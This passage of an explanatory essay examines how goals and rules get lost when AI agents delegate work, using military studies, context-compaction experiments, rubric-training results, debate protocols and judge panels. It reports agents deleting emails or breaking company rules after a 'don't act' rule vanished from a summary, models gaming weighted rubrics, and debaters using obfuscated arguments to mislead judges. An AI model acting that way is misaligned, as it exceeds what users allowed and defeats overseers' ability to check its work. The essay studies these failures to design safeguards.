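Of the 35 statements, 34 described the desired outcome but only eight gave the higher-level purpose. More than a third of the content was about the plan, which already appeared elsewhere in the orders. Anti-goals were the rarest component. Klein suggested that purposes may have been scarce because no higher-level unit took part in the exercises. In a survey Stewart also reviews, 76 Australian officers ranked purpose third of eight components in importance and anti-goals last.

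Orchestrators should probably give anti-goals more space than these officers would, because officers share years of training about what not to do, while an executor has never worked at the company. In the trace matrix for the subscription review, two of the three empty rows (R8 and R9) were about things that must not happen.

### How often subordinates act on the intent

In the 2000 article *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, Shattuck tested whether intent survives a single hand-over. Four US Army battalions took part, each with its commander and four company commanders. The battalion commanders received an order to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack, and had a week to write their own orders, including a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to plan their part and brief it back.

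An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, the companies could not complete their mission but could still serve the battalion commander's larger aims. In the other, the companies had succeeded easily and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders said what they expected their company commanders to do, then read the responses and judged whether they matched those expectations.

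Shattuck's 32 cases came from four battalions, with four company commanders in each and two reports per company commander. The battalion commanders saw a match in 17 cases, or 53%. Shattuck discounted six of these, which left 11, or 34%. In three of the six, the company commander had misread the situation and arrived at the right decision by accident. In the other three, the decision differed substantially, but the battalion commander thought the company commander was "thinking along the right lines".

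Company commanders who matched had typically worked out where friendly and enemy forces were, referred to the statement of intent, and planned to coordinate with their neighbours. Those who didn't match generally ignored the statement. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when an event nearby put the battalion's larger aims at risk, and some disagreed with their commander about what a term such as "delay" meant. How long they had served under the same commander, which ranged from one week to 21 months, seemed to make no difference.

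Stewart objects to the way Shattuck counted matches. A statement of intent can specify one solution or set limits that allow several. Shattuck seems to have asked whether company commanders chose the action their superior had in mind, not whether their choice fell within the intent. If the three "right lines" cases count as matches, the total rises to 14 of 32, or 44%. Some of the 15 responses that the battalion commanders rejected may also have been within the intent, but nobody checked.

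The objection is reasonable, so 34% probably underestimates how often subordinates served the intent. But three of the original matches were accidents, and an orchestrator that looked only at results would have counted them as successes. The study was also small and took place on paper. It shows that written intent often fails to guide decisions, but because it had no comparison group without statements of intent, it doesn't show how much worse the decisions would have been without them.

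### Restating the task before starting

Armies also use backbriefs, in which a subordinate explains to the commander how they plan to carry out an order. This tells the commander more than repeating the order would, because someone can repeat words they have misunderstood. For an AI executor, a backbrief could work as follows:

1. The executor reads its instructions and does nothing else yet.
2. It writes down, in its own words, the purpose of its part, what it will deliver, what it will not do, and anything it has assumed.
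3. The orchestrator compares this with the requirements that the part is meant to serve, and corrects any differences.
4. The executor starts work once the orchestrator has approved the corrected version.

For example, the executor collecting usage figures might write, "I will count the logins on each administration page." The orchestrator can then point out that some programs use a tool without logging in. Correcting the plan at this stage takes one message, whereas correcting the final report could mean collecting the figures again. GPT-5's executor, however, would have written that it was looking for a song, and the orchestrator would not have noticed anything wrong because the song was its own idea.

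A backbrief can therefore reveal differences between the executor's understanding and the orchestrator's, but not mistakes they share. If the orchestrator has forgotten R8, which protects records the company must keep, both will accept a plan that leaves it out. The finance director would probably notice the omission, so it is worth having the director read at least the backbriefs for parts that could do permanent damage.

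The company commanders in Shattuck's test had briefed their plans back, and most still decided differently from their superiors when the plans broke down. Including a surprise in the backbrief may help. For example, the orchestrator could ask what the executor would do if a vendor's export showed no logins but thousands of automated requests. This is a small version of Shattuck's test, which all four battalion commanders considered worthwhile.

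### Handing over to a later self

An agent that works alone can also lose part of the goal. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. When a long session nears that limit, the program running the agent usually replaces the earlier conversation with a summary, a step known as compaction. The agent then works from the summary, much as an executor works from its instructions. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, reported that an agent had started deleting emails despite being told to confirm before acting.

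That incident prompted an experiment by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*. They asked an agent running on gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and added "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary. After compaction, a message prompted it to continue but did not give it permission to delete, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the rule. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%), and in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had lost the rule (37%). When the user restated the rule after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13.

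Across a larger set of tests, the summarizing methods kept only 17% of such rules on average. Many of those tests placed a rule at the start of a long series of loosely related conversations, where a summary might reasonably drop it. But even among 126 rules that had appeared naturally in software projects, no method kept more than 28.6%. The methods most often dropped rules about how to work, as opposed to what to deliver. Marking a rule as important helped somewhat.

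Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, found a similar pattern with seven models from different developers. Each received a rule, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. None complied with the request while the rule was in view. After one round of compaction, the models broke the rule in 30% of runs on average, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for two other models. In a separate test, violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction. Chen deliberately used very short summaries, so the rates may be higher than in ordinary use.

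Two further tests indicate that the missing rule was the cause. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of runs when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and in none when the same summary included it. It also broke the rule in 53% of runs when working from summaries written by DeepSeek's model, compared with 7% when working from its own. Choosing a reliable model to carry out the task is therefore of limited help if the model that writes its instructions leaves out the rule.

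Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety rules, such as not deleting a live database. Models tend to follow the general rules even when nobody mentions them. R9, which says that the agent may only recommend, is a company rule that an agent couldn't infer from general knowledge. If compaction drops it, an agent that read it on the first day of the subscription review might cancel a contract on the third.

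Keeping the rules separate from the summary is effective. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message, copy any rules into a list, and attach that list to every summary. The list kept over 90% of the rules. Chen's version restores the rules' exact wording after each compaction, which cut violations to zero using about 47 tokens (roughly 35 words). Chen also found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the standing instructions that many programs leave untouched during compaction.

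### Comparing the remedies

Besides restating the task and keeping a separate list of rules, developers have tried attaching the original request to every part, writing a contract for each part, and enforcing limits on what executors may do. The table shows how these remedies might work in the subscription review.

| Remedy | Could prevent | Would not prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Attach the original request | The orchestrator forgets to pass on the budget target (R3) | Nobody mentions the records (R8), because the director never thought of them |
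| Write a contract for each part | An executor stops halfway and reports that it has finished | The contract itself leaves out service accounts (R5) |
| Permissions that can only narrow | An executor cancels a subscription (R9) | An executor counts only people's logins (R5) |
| Backbrief | An executor misreads "usage" | The orchestrator has misread it too |

When the original request is attached to each part, it doesn't have to be passed along through a series of hand-overs. *OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps the user's request available while an agent works through subtasks one at a time, even after the agent's context is compacted. The paper tests the system on 104 everyday tasks, with and without splitting, and with and without a final check against the original request. Scores run from 0 to 1, and the average time per task is in brackets.

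| | No final check | Final check |
|---|---|---|
| Whole task at once | 0.771 (28 minutes) | 0.804 (30 minutes) |
| Split into subtasks | 0.804 (38 minutes) | 0.821 (54 minutes) |

Splitting the task did no harm on average in Zheng and colleagues' study, unlike in *Lost in Delegation*. Including the original request may be part of the reason, but they did not test a version without it. The compaction studies give better evidence, because Chen changed only whether the rule was present. Sending everyone the same words also had a positive effect when Srinivasan and colleagues had managers give every coder a safety document.

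However, sending every executor the full request takes up space in each one's context, may reveal confidential material, and can lead an executor to take on work that belongs to others. An executor collecting usage figures, for example, doesn't need the contract prices. A reasonable compromise is to send each executor the requirements in their original wording and let it look up the rest.

A delegation contract states what an executor must deliver, what counts as finished, and when it must return control. *ScopeAct* (Zhang, 2026) uses one in an agent that operates a smartphone. A large model divides the task into subgoals, each with a condition for completion, such as the saved expense appearing on the screen. It also supplies the exact text to type, so an amount such as 307.01 reaches the form unchanged. A small, cheap model then chooses the taps and swipes. It hands control back when it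 gets stuck, and the program intervenes if the screen keeps repeating or the small model has taken 12 actions on one subgoal.

| Version | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 96.3 |
| Large model chooses every action, no contract | 79.9 |
| No final review against the original instruction | 74.4 |
| No help when the small model gets stuck | 60.3 |
| Small model receives the whole task as one subgoal, no large model | 16.7 |

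The last row shows that passing on the original request is not enough for a weak executor, which also needs someone to plan the work and step in when it goes wrong. Reporting problems helped much more here than in the experiment by Stojanovska and colleagues. One likely reason is that Zhang's large model could see the current screen and the history of actions, while Stojanovska's orchestrators had only the executor's account. However, there is no comparison of precise and vague contracts, so the results support the arrangement as a whole more than they support written completion conditions. Phone tasks also suit contracts unusually well because the screen shows whether an expense has been saved, whereas it is harder to check whether someone has considered every relevant use of a tool.

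Contracts and attached requests both depend on the executor following what it reads. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proposes enforcing limits with a program outside the model. At the start of a session, someone declares the task's purpose, the actions it requires and the files or services it may access. At each hand-over, the program allows the executor only the actions that are in both the orchestrator's permissions and the executor's own role (A₁ ∩ A₂). Prohibited combinations of actions accumulate (X₁ ∪ X₂), so no agent further down the chain can remove one. As long as the program works and someone declared the prohibition, it survives each hand-over with probability 1, instead of the 0.95 used in the earlier calculation.

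This would suit R9 very well. If the session includes no permission to cancel subscriptions, it doesn't matter whether the orchestrator remembers to forbid cancelling them. In Muruaga's tests, which forced agents to attempt harmful actions, checking each action against the declared intent cut the success rate of destructive actions from 38.6% to 4.0%. But the restrictions also blocked legitimate work, and the share of tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another. Permissions also can't make an executor do anything, so they won't produce the more thorough work that R5 asks for.

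There is less evidence for backbriefs. Shattuck did not compare battalions with and without them, and Wang and colleagues' result is about a user repeating a rule, not an agent explaining its plan. The main argument for backbriefs is that an executor can write one in seconds.

In the subscription review, it would make sense to enforce R9 through permissions and send the other requirements to every executor in their original wording. Each part would also have a contract, and the orchestrator could ask for a backbrief where "usage" or "redundant" might mean several things. The contract should also specify what the executor reports back. The executor collecting usage data, for example, should return its figures with a list of the pages it could not open, the tools for which it found no records and the assumptions it made. Without that list, a reviewer can't tell whether a tool with no recorded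 usage was unused or its records were inaccessible.

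## Judging the parts one at a time

After the executors report back, someone has to judge each part of their work. Every part can deserve approval even when the whole is wrong. This may happen because the goal depends on how the parts relate, because the criteria leave out or undervalue something the goal needs, or because there is a flaw that nobody can trace to a particular part.

### True statements that give a false account

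*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested whether automatic checkers detect a false account that contains only true statements. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and Amy later goes out with John. The false version reports the same three events but puts the outing with John first, which makes it seem to have provoked the violence and shifts the blame to Amy.

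They started from 1,303 summaries of literary texts and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, a program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a fluent new summary in the shuffled order. They measured the shuffling by the share of pairs of events in the wrong order. For example, five events form ten pairs, and swapping two neighbouring events reverses one of them, or 10%. The easiest false summaries had 80–90% of pairs reversed and the hardest 5–15%. People checked 200 of the false summaries and found that at least 96% at each level of difficulty had changed the meaning, while at least 98% had left the events intact.

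Each score below is the percent chance that a checker rates a true summary above a false one, so 50 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| FactScore, which checks each fact separately | 50.5 |
| Three checkers that work sentence by sentence | 51.6 to 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini reading the whole summary | 64.2 |
| DoveScore, which checks each fact and then the order of events | 65.3 |

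FactScore also ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the 14-point gap between it and the whole-summary reading comes mostly from splitting the summary. A stronger model would not help FactScore much, because the true and false versions contain the same facts and a perfect fact checker would score them the same. A stronger model would probably help a judge that reads the whole summary. Among the Qwen models tested, which are now more than a year old, the score rose steadily with size, from 50.9 to 63.5.

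Zheng and colleagues propose a new method, DoveScore, which multiplies the share of events that are true by a score for their order. Suppose a summary contains five events and five descriptions, all true, but one pair of events is reversed. The order score is 0.9 and the total is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.95, compared with 1 for the correct version. Ordinary checking errors can hide a difference that small, which may be why DoveScore scored only 57.9 on the hardest summaries.

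The same thing could happen in the subscription review. Suppose the IT department removed the login link to a tool in February, and use of the tool fell sharply in March. If the usage report lists the drop first, the tool looks unpopular and removing the link looks like tidying up. A reviewer who checks the two statements separately will approve both.

### A spending list that adds up

A list can also mislead through what it leaves out. In the subscription review, the executor built its spending list from the finance workbook, which does not include subscriptions that staff pay for with company cards. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the final list has 180 subscriptions to keep, costing $395,000 in total, and that staff spend another $21,000 on subscriptions by card. One reviewer checks every line against the workbook and finds no errors. Another confirms that the total is below the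 $400,000 target. Neither check shows that the company is paying $416,000, which is over the target.

Both reviewers did their jobs properly. Completeness (R1) is a property of the whole list, and no single line can show whether the list has it. The executor copied the list from the workbook, so the two agree, and checking the lines more carefully would only make the reviewers more confident. To find the gap, someone has to compare the list with a source the executor did not use, such as the card statements.

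### How a review can score 90% and fail

Rubrics raise a different problem, because the judge combines several separate verdicts into one score. The usual formula is

R = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the judge considers it met and 0 if not. In a common training method, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored above the group's average.

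The invented rubric below applies to two versions of the subscription review. As in the earlier example, cancelling a $3,000 file converter would stop the accounting program from receiving invoices. Review A cancels the converter, which brings the total to $399,500. Review B keeps it and reports to the finance director that the total is $402,500, which is over the target.

| Criterion | Weight | Review A | Review B |
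|---|---|---|---|
| Covers every subscription in the workbook | 15 | Met | Met |
| Gives one recommendation for each (R2) | 15 | Met | Met |
| Brings the total within the target (R3) | 20 | Met | Not met |
| Compares yearly costs (R7) | 15 | Met | Met |
| Cites evidence that readers can find (R10) | 15 | Met | Met |
| Opens with a clear summary | 10 | Met | Met |
| Breaks no integration (R6) | 10 | Not met | Met |
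| **Score** | **100** | **90** | **80** |

Under the recorded limits on R3, savings do not justify breaking an integration, so Review A fails the goal. Review B is more useful, but a model trained on this rubric would learn to write reviews like A. Every verdict in the table is correct. The problem is the weighted sum, which lets success on an easy item make up for failure on an essential one.

Giving R6 a weight of 40 would reverse the order here. But the rubric also leaves out notice deadlines (R4), use by programs (R5), company records (R8) and the rule against acting on recommendations (R9). A review could violate all four without losing a point, whatever the weights.

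### What happens when models train on rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated errors by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, using either a weak or a strong model as judge. Three stronger models then re-examined the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. With the weak judge, the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during medical training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common error with either judge was to mark a criterion as met when the answer satisfied only some of its requirements.

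A stronger judge did not solve the problem of gaps. The reversal mentioned earlier appeared after medical training with the strong judge. The three models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise.

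One likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight rewarded answers for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for being correct or avoiding something. Listing what a good answer includes is much easier than listing all the ways an answer can go wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues note that their evidence for this explanation is correlational.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives more direct evidence about the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria written by physicians and kept out of training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

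| | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

One of the trained model's answers gave more than 2,000 characters of other advice before it mentioned calling 911. The incentive was already visible in the untrained model's answers. Adding the name of a relevant item to them, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

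The grouped version, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels those points. In the subscription example, R3 and R6 could form one group worth 30 points. Reviews A and B would then both score 70, and a review that found the missing $2,500 elsewhere would score 100.

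Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none, so length was not the main cause. Even ProRubric left the model well below its untrained level. Success in one group can still make up for failure in another.

The harm also depends on the subject. For writing tasks, two judges without a rubric almost always preferred the model trained with a weighted sum. For science, one judge preferred the untrained model 1% of the time and the other preferred it 90% of the time. A weighted sum may do little harm when an answer has many desirable qualities and none is essential.

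Other remedies change the criteria. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out a random selection of them at each training step, which makes the rubric harder to exploit but cannot supply missing criteria. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes repairing a rubric's defects before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) describes revising the criteria during training in response to the model's errors.

### When rewarding subtasks helps

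Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, found that rewarding parts of a task can bring a model closer to the goal. One model, the proposer, explores a simulated environment, invents a task, completes it and marks subtasks along the way. A program saves the environment's state at each subtask and at the end. A second model, the solver, then attempts the task from its description alone. The solver earns a reward of 1 if it leaves the environment in the saved final state, and otherwise a reward equal to the share of subtasks it reached.

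The table shows the percentage of tasks completed after training, according to each benchmark's own tests.

| Benchmark | Reward for the final result only | Subtasks added |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 65.7 | 84.3 |
| ScienceWorld (science experiments) | 24.7 | 42.9 |
| AppWorld (tasks using everyday apps) | 45.8 | 59.7 |

Subtask rewards helped because a solver that always fails learns nothing from a reward given only for the final result. By the end of AppWorld training, about 22% of attempts earned no reward with subtask rewards, compared with 39% without them. The benefit was greatest on the most complex tasks.

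The proposer earned extra reward for each subtask it marked, so it could have padded its tasks with irrelevant ones. To check, Liu and colleagues worked backwards from the final result of each AppWorld task to find the steps that contributed to it. A larger share of the proposer's steps contributed when it marked subtasks than when it did not. By the end of training, it marked only 2.3 subtasks per task on average. The comparison between training with and without subtasks doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the subtask rewards, because adding subtasks also changed the tasks the proposer invented.

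Explorer-Zero differs from rubric training mainly by comparing the final result with a known correct one. Finishing the task always earns the maximum reward of 1, so the solver gains nothing by stopping early, as the robots in *STRUCTRL* sometimes did. But a solver that reaches every subtask and misses the final state also earns the maximum. In AppWorld, the comparison covers only the apps that the task names and the proposer changed, so a solver could damage something in another app without losing reward, much as Review A broke the accounting program.

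The subscription review has no saved correct answer to compare with. Rewarding an agent for finding contracts or collecting usage figures might still help train it for such work, but only if its complete recommendations are also judged separately.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The AI safety researchers Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano found a harder problem in 2020, when they had people debate physics questions before human judges. They report in *Debate update* that dishonest debaters sometimes made claims that were each correct but misleading together. They fixed this by adding a question to each round about which overall answer was better, given the answers so far. The honest debater could then attack what the claims implied together instead of having to choose one of the correct claims to attack.

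They had no fix for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a few false steps, where both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither knows which steps are false. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but finding its factors is extremely difficult. A dishonest debater could claim that it is prime because it has no factor below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't say which without finding a factor.

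Spot checks help little. If one of an argument's 1,000 steps is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. If the judge misses it, the argument looks just like an honest one. A debater can build such an argument without knowing where its flaws are by repeatedly choosing sub-claims that sound relevant and have about an even chance of being false if the answer is wrong.

In the RSA case, the honest debater might still persuade the judge that a missing factor is hard to spot. Barnes and Christiano found no similar response for the physics questions. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to check, or robust enough that it would take many errors to make it wrong. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute wrote in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate needs, among other things, a solution to obfuscated arguments.

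### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* drops the requirement that the second debater find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims, and Bob, the estimator, only says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a sub-claim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the debate continues with that sub-claim. In the last round, a person judges the remaining claim directly. In each round, Alice gains in proportion to Bob's error if she names its direction correctly, and loses otherwise.

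Suppose Alice splits a false claim into four sub-claims, of which exactly one is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob can give each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says the estimate is too low, Alice gains 0.25 three times out of four and loses 0.75 one time in four. The average is 0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0, so Alice gains nothing on average by obfuscating.

But Bob can say the same about an honest argument. If all four sub-claims are true and the conclusion needs all of them, Bob can insist that one is false. Bob is completely wrong about the conclusion, but off by only 25 percentage points on each sub-claim. If Alice keeps splitting each sub-claim into four, for five levels in total, there are 1,024 pieces and Bob is off by less than 0.1 points on each, so Alice can gain almost nothing by pointing out the error.

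The protocol therefore requires Alice's honest arguments to be stable. An argument has stability ρ if the chance that its conclusion changes is at most ρε when each sub-claim has at most an ε chance of error. A proof with ten necessary steps has ρ = 10. The earlier claim, which holds if most papers support it, has a ρ of about 4 when two thirds of them do, however many papers there are. An honest Alice can expect a reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the depth of the debate. At a depth of three, this minimum is 1/256 for the claim about papers, but only 1/10,000 for an argument that needs ten steps at every level.

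Alice must also be able to answer every sub-claim correctly. If an honest argument fails either condition, the protocol may reject a true claim. The protocol still gives a dishonest Alice no advantage on average, though individual debates can go wrong. Each claim must also be split into only a few sub-claims, because the proven limit on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims, which is 512 for three and about a billion for ten. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in the original version's main theorem.

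Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), two of the method's inventors, explain in *Prover-Estimator Debate* that enough independent evidence guarantees a stable argument. They leave open whether people can tell if evidence is independent. In the discussion below the article, Irving adds that Alice and Bob need similar abilities, since a much stronger Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. In the same discussion, Barnes praises the mathematics but doubts that the method solves the original examples, because it excludes arguments in which every step has to be right. That exclusion matters for the subscription review, where one missed deadline can mean the goal isn't met.

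Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained language models on the full protocol, apparently for the first time. Their debaters answered questions about long passages, but ended up using strategies that exploited the estimator or conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach. However, their models had only about a billion parameters, and the schedule allowed at most 20 updates to the prover. The experiment shows that the protocol does not work automatically, but it is weak evidence about larger models with more training.

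### Early experiments with isolated judges

Some older experiments directly tested what people and models can do when they see only one part. Ought (2020) asked people to judge arguments about film reviews they had not read. An expert who had read the review made a claim about it and supported it with sub-claims and quotations. A second expert chose quotations against the claim. Each judge saw one step, and a claim passed only if the judges found every step convincing.

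At its best settings, the method approved 10 of 24 true claims and only 1 of 25 false ones. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results, and under other reasonable settings as few as 60% of the approved claims were true.

At the settings Ought used to study errors, the method wrongly approved nine claims. In eight of them, judges overlooked that important evidence was missing. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's *political statement* had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The sub-claims showed that the film was political and that the reviewer was glad it had spread, but the reviewer was actually pleased about its artistic view of history. The opposing expert could not point this out, because the rules allowed only quotations, and a quotation cannot show that something is missing.

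The judges in Ought's experiment were people, but language models now judge large numbers of criteria. The models seem to have the same weakness. In 32.9% of the wrongly credited criteria that Mahmoud and colleagues analysed, the judge had overlooked a missing requirement.

Separate contexts also have a benefit. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2023) compared three ways for a model to answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions: reasoning step by step, answering subquestions in one context, and answering each subquestion in a separate context. It also tested whether the model's written reasoning was faithful, meaning that it reflected how the model reached its answer.

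| | Step by step | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to errors added to the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading context (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity suggests that the answer depends on the written reasoning. The misleading context might include a user's suggestion of a wrong answer. Separate contexts offered some protection because the model didn't see the suggestion while it answered the subquestions. They also lowered accuracy by about four points, probably because the model couldn't see useful context either. The model was from the Claude 1.3 generation, so the size of the trade-off may have changed. But delegation still lowered accuracy on recent facts in the later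 systems tested by Stojanovska and colleagues.

### What to show a judge

These results suggest showing a judge the parent goal and the sibling parts (the other parts of the same task) along with the part itself, and asking directly what is missing. The table gives invented examples for the spending list.

| Addition | Question for the judge | What the judge might notice |
|---|---|---|
| The parent goal, to review every subscription the company pays for | Could this list be accurate and the goal still fail? | The workbook may not be the only record of spending |
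| The sibling parts, including the usage figures | Does anything here conflict with another part, or appear only there? | Forty people use a design tool that is not on the list |
| A question about omissions | What should be here but isn't? | Subscriptions that staff pay for by card |

The judge should be able to answer in their own words, since Ought's experts could see gaps that the rules did not let them describe. Asking for something specific also helps, because "Name one way the company could pay for software that would not appear here" is harder to answer carelessly than "Is the list complete?" Adding more judges who see only the list would help little, because they would probably all miss the same thing.

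But a judge who sees everything may let a persuasive summary influence their opinion of a weak part, much as a user's suggestion influenced the model in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' experiment. The judge could avoid this by recording a verdict on the part alone before seeing the rest and answering the three questions. None of these experiments tested that combination. It would take longer, so it makes most sense for parts like the spending list, where any omission is repeated in later parts.

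## Combining verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole

Once reviewers have judged every part, someone has to combine their verdicts, and this step can introduce new errors. In the subscription review, combining them means deciding whether the whole list of cancellations is safe to carry out. In the safety assessment of a new AI model, it may mean turning dozens of research results into one probability.

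### Judgements that remain after the split

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan in which AI agents research whether the next AI model is scheming and produce a final estimate of the probability that it isn't. Developers cannot check this estimate by releasing the model and waiting, because the first clear sign of an error could be a catastrophe.

Even after this task is split, some parts still need contested judgement. For example, researchers might train a model to misbehave in a known way and experiment on it. Someone then has to decide how much the result shows about a different model, and experts may disagree about that however narrow the question is. Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all assume that one person can give a clear and correct answer to each part.

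Bowkis and colleagues argue that splitting still helps as long as each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole. They leave open how often this is true of alignment research. The condition also seems too weak. Suppose a person would judge the whole correctly 70% of the time and each of ten parts 95% of the time. If the combined verdict depends on all ten parts and the errors are independent, all ten judgments are right only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). The person would do better to judge the whole directly, even though each part is much easier.

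If the errors tended to occur together, all ten parts would be right at the same time more often. But when the parts are separate pieces of evidence for the same conclusion, errors that occur together make the conclusion less reliable.

### Ten reports that are worth one

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest the next model is not scheming. All ten might assume the same theory of how AI agents behave. Their paper gives no figures, so the ones below are invented.

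Suppose each report comes out positive with probability 0.8 if the model is safe and 0.4 if it is not. One positive report then doubles the odds that the model is safe (0.8/0.4 = 2). If the odds start even, ten independent positive reports raise them to 2¹⁰, or 1,024 to 1.

Now suppose that all ten rely on a framework that has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, and that a wrong framework always produces a positive report. The probability of ten positive reports is then:

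- if the model is safe, 0.9 × 0.8¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.197
- if it is not, 0.9 × 0.4¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100

The odds are 0.197/0.100, or about 2 to 1, which is what a single independent report would have given. Even a very small chance of a shared error matters:

| Chance that the framework is wrong | 0 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds after ten positive reports | 1,024 to 1 | 98 to 1 | 12 to 1 | 2 to 1 |

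Further positive reports would lower the odds that the model is safe. With a 10% chance that the framework is wrong, those odds are 3.8 to 1 after four positive reports, 2 to 1 after ten and 1.1 to 1 after twenty. Even a safe model should fail some of the tests, so a long run of only positive reports suggests that the framework is wrong. Eight positive reports and two negative ones would be much better evidence of safety, at 28 to 1, because a wrong framework could not have produced the negative ones.

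Errors can be related because the agents share weights and training data, because human reviewers share biases, or because the papers share methods. Bowkis and colleagues add that a group of papers can be dependent even if no two of them are. For example, suppose someone tosses two coins, and consider the statements that the first is heads, that the second is heads, and that the two match. Knowing whether one statement is true doesn't help you predict either of the others, but knowing whether two are true settles the third. Checking papers in pairs would therefore miss this kind of dependence.

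According to Bowkis and colleagues, no existing protocol combines verdicts on the parts into a verdict on the whole well. Debate, for instance, splits a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, in which the conclusion follows if the steps are true. But a safety assessment has to weigh uncertain steps that may all fail for the same reason.

In a comment under Bowkis and colleagues' summary on the forum LessWrong, one reader objects that people already discount work they trust less. On this view, the main harm from unreliable AI research is lost productivity, since millions of AI-written papers might change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones would. This is plausible, but the discount has to apply to the whole set of papers. If a reader treats each of the ten reports as multiplying the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, the odds still reach 58 to 1 (1.5¹⁰). To choose the right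 discount for the whole set, the reader has to estimate how far the reports share errors.

### How many votes a panel is worth

Several studies from 2026 have measured shared errors in panels of AI judges. They use a standard formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as *n* judges whose errors have an average correlation of *r*:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

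*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had models choose the better of two answers. *SynthAVE* (2026) used a panel to check labels for online shopping.

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
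| Hossain and colleagues: five small open-weight models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE*: combinations of models and prompts | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

When all nine of Kohli's judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. Established methods of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and an independent one, even with access to the correct answers. Some of the "errors" are debatable, because Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed.

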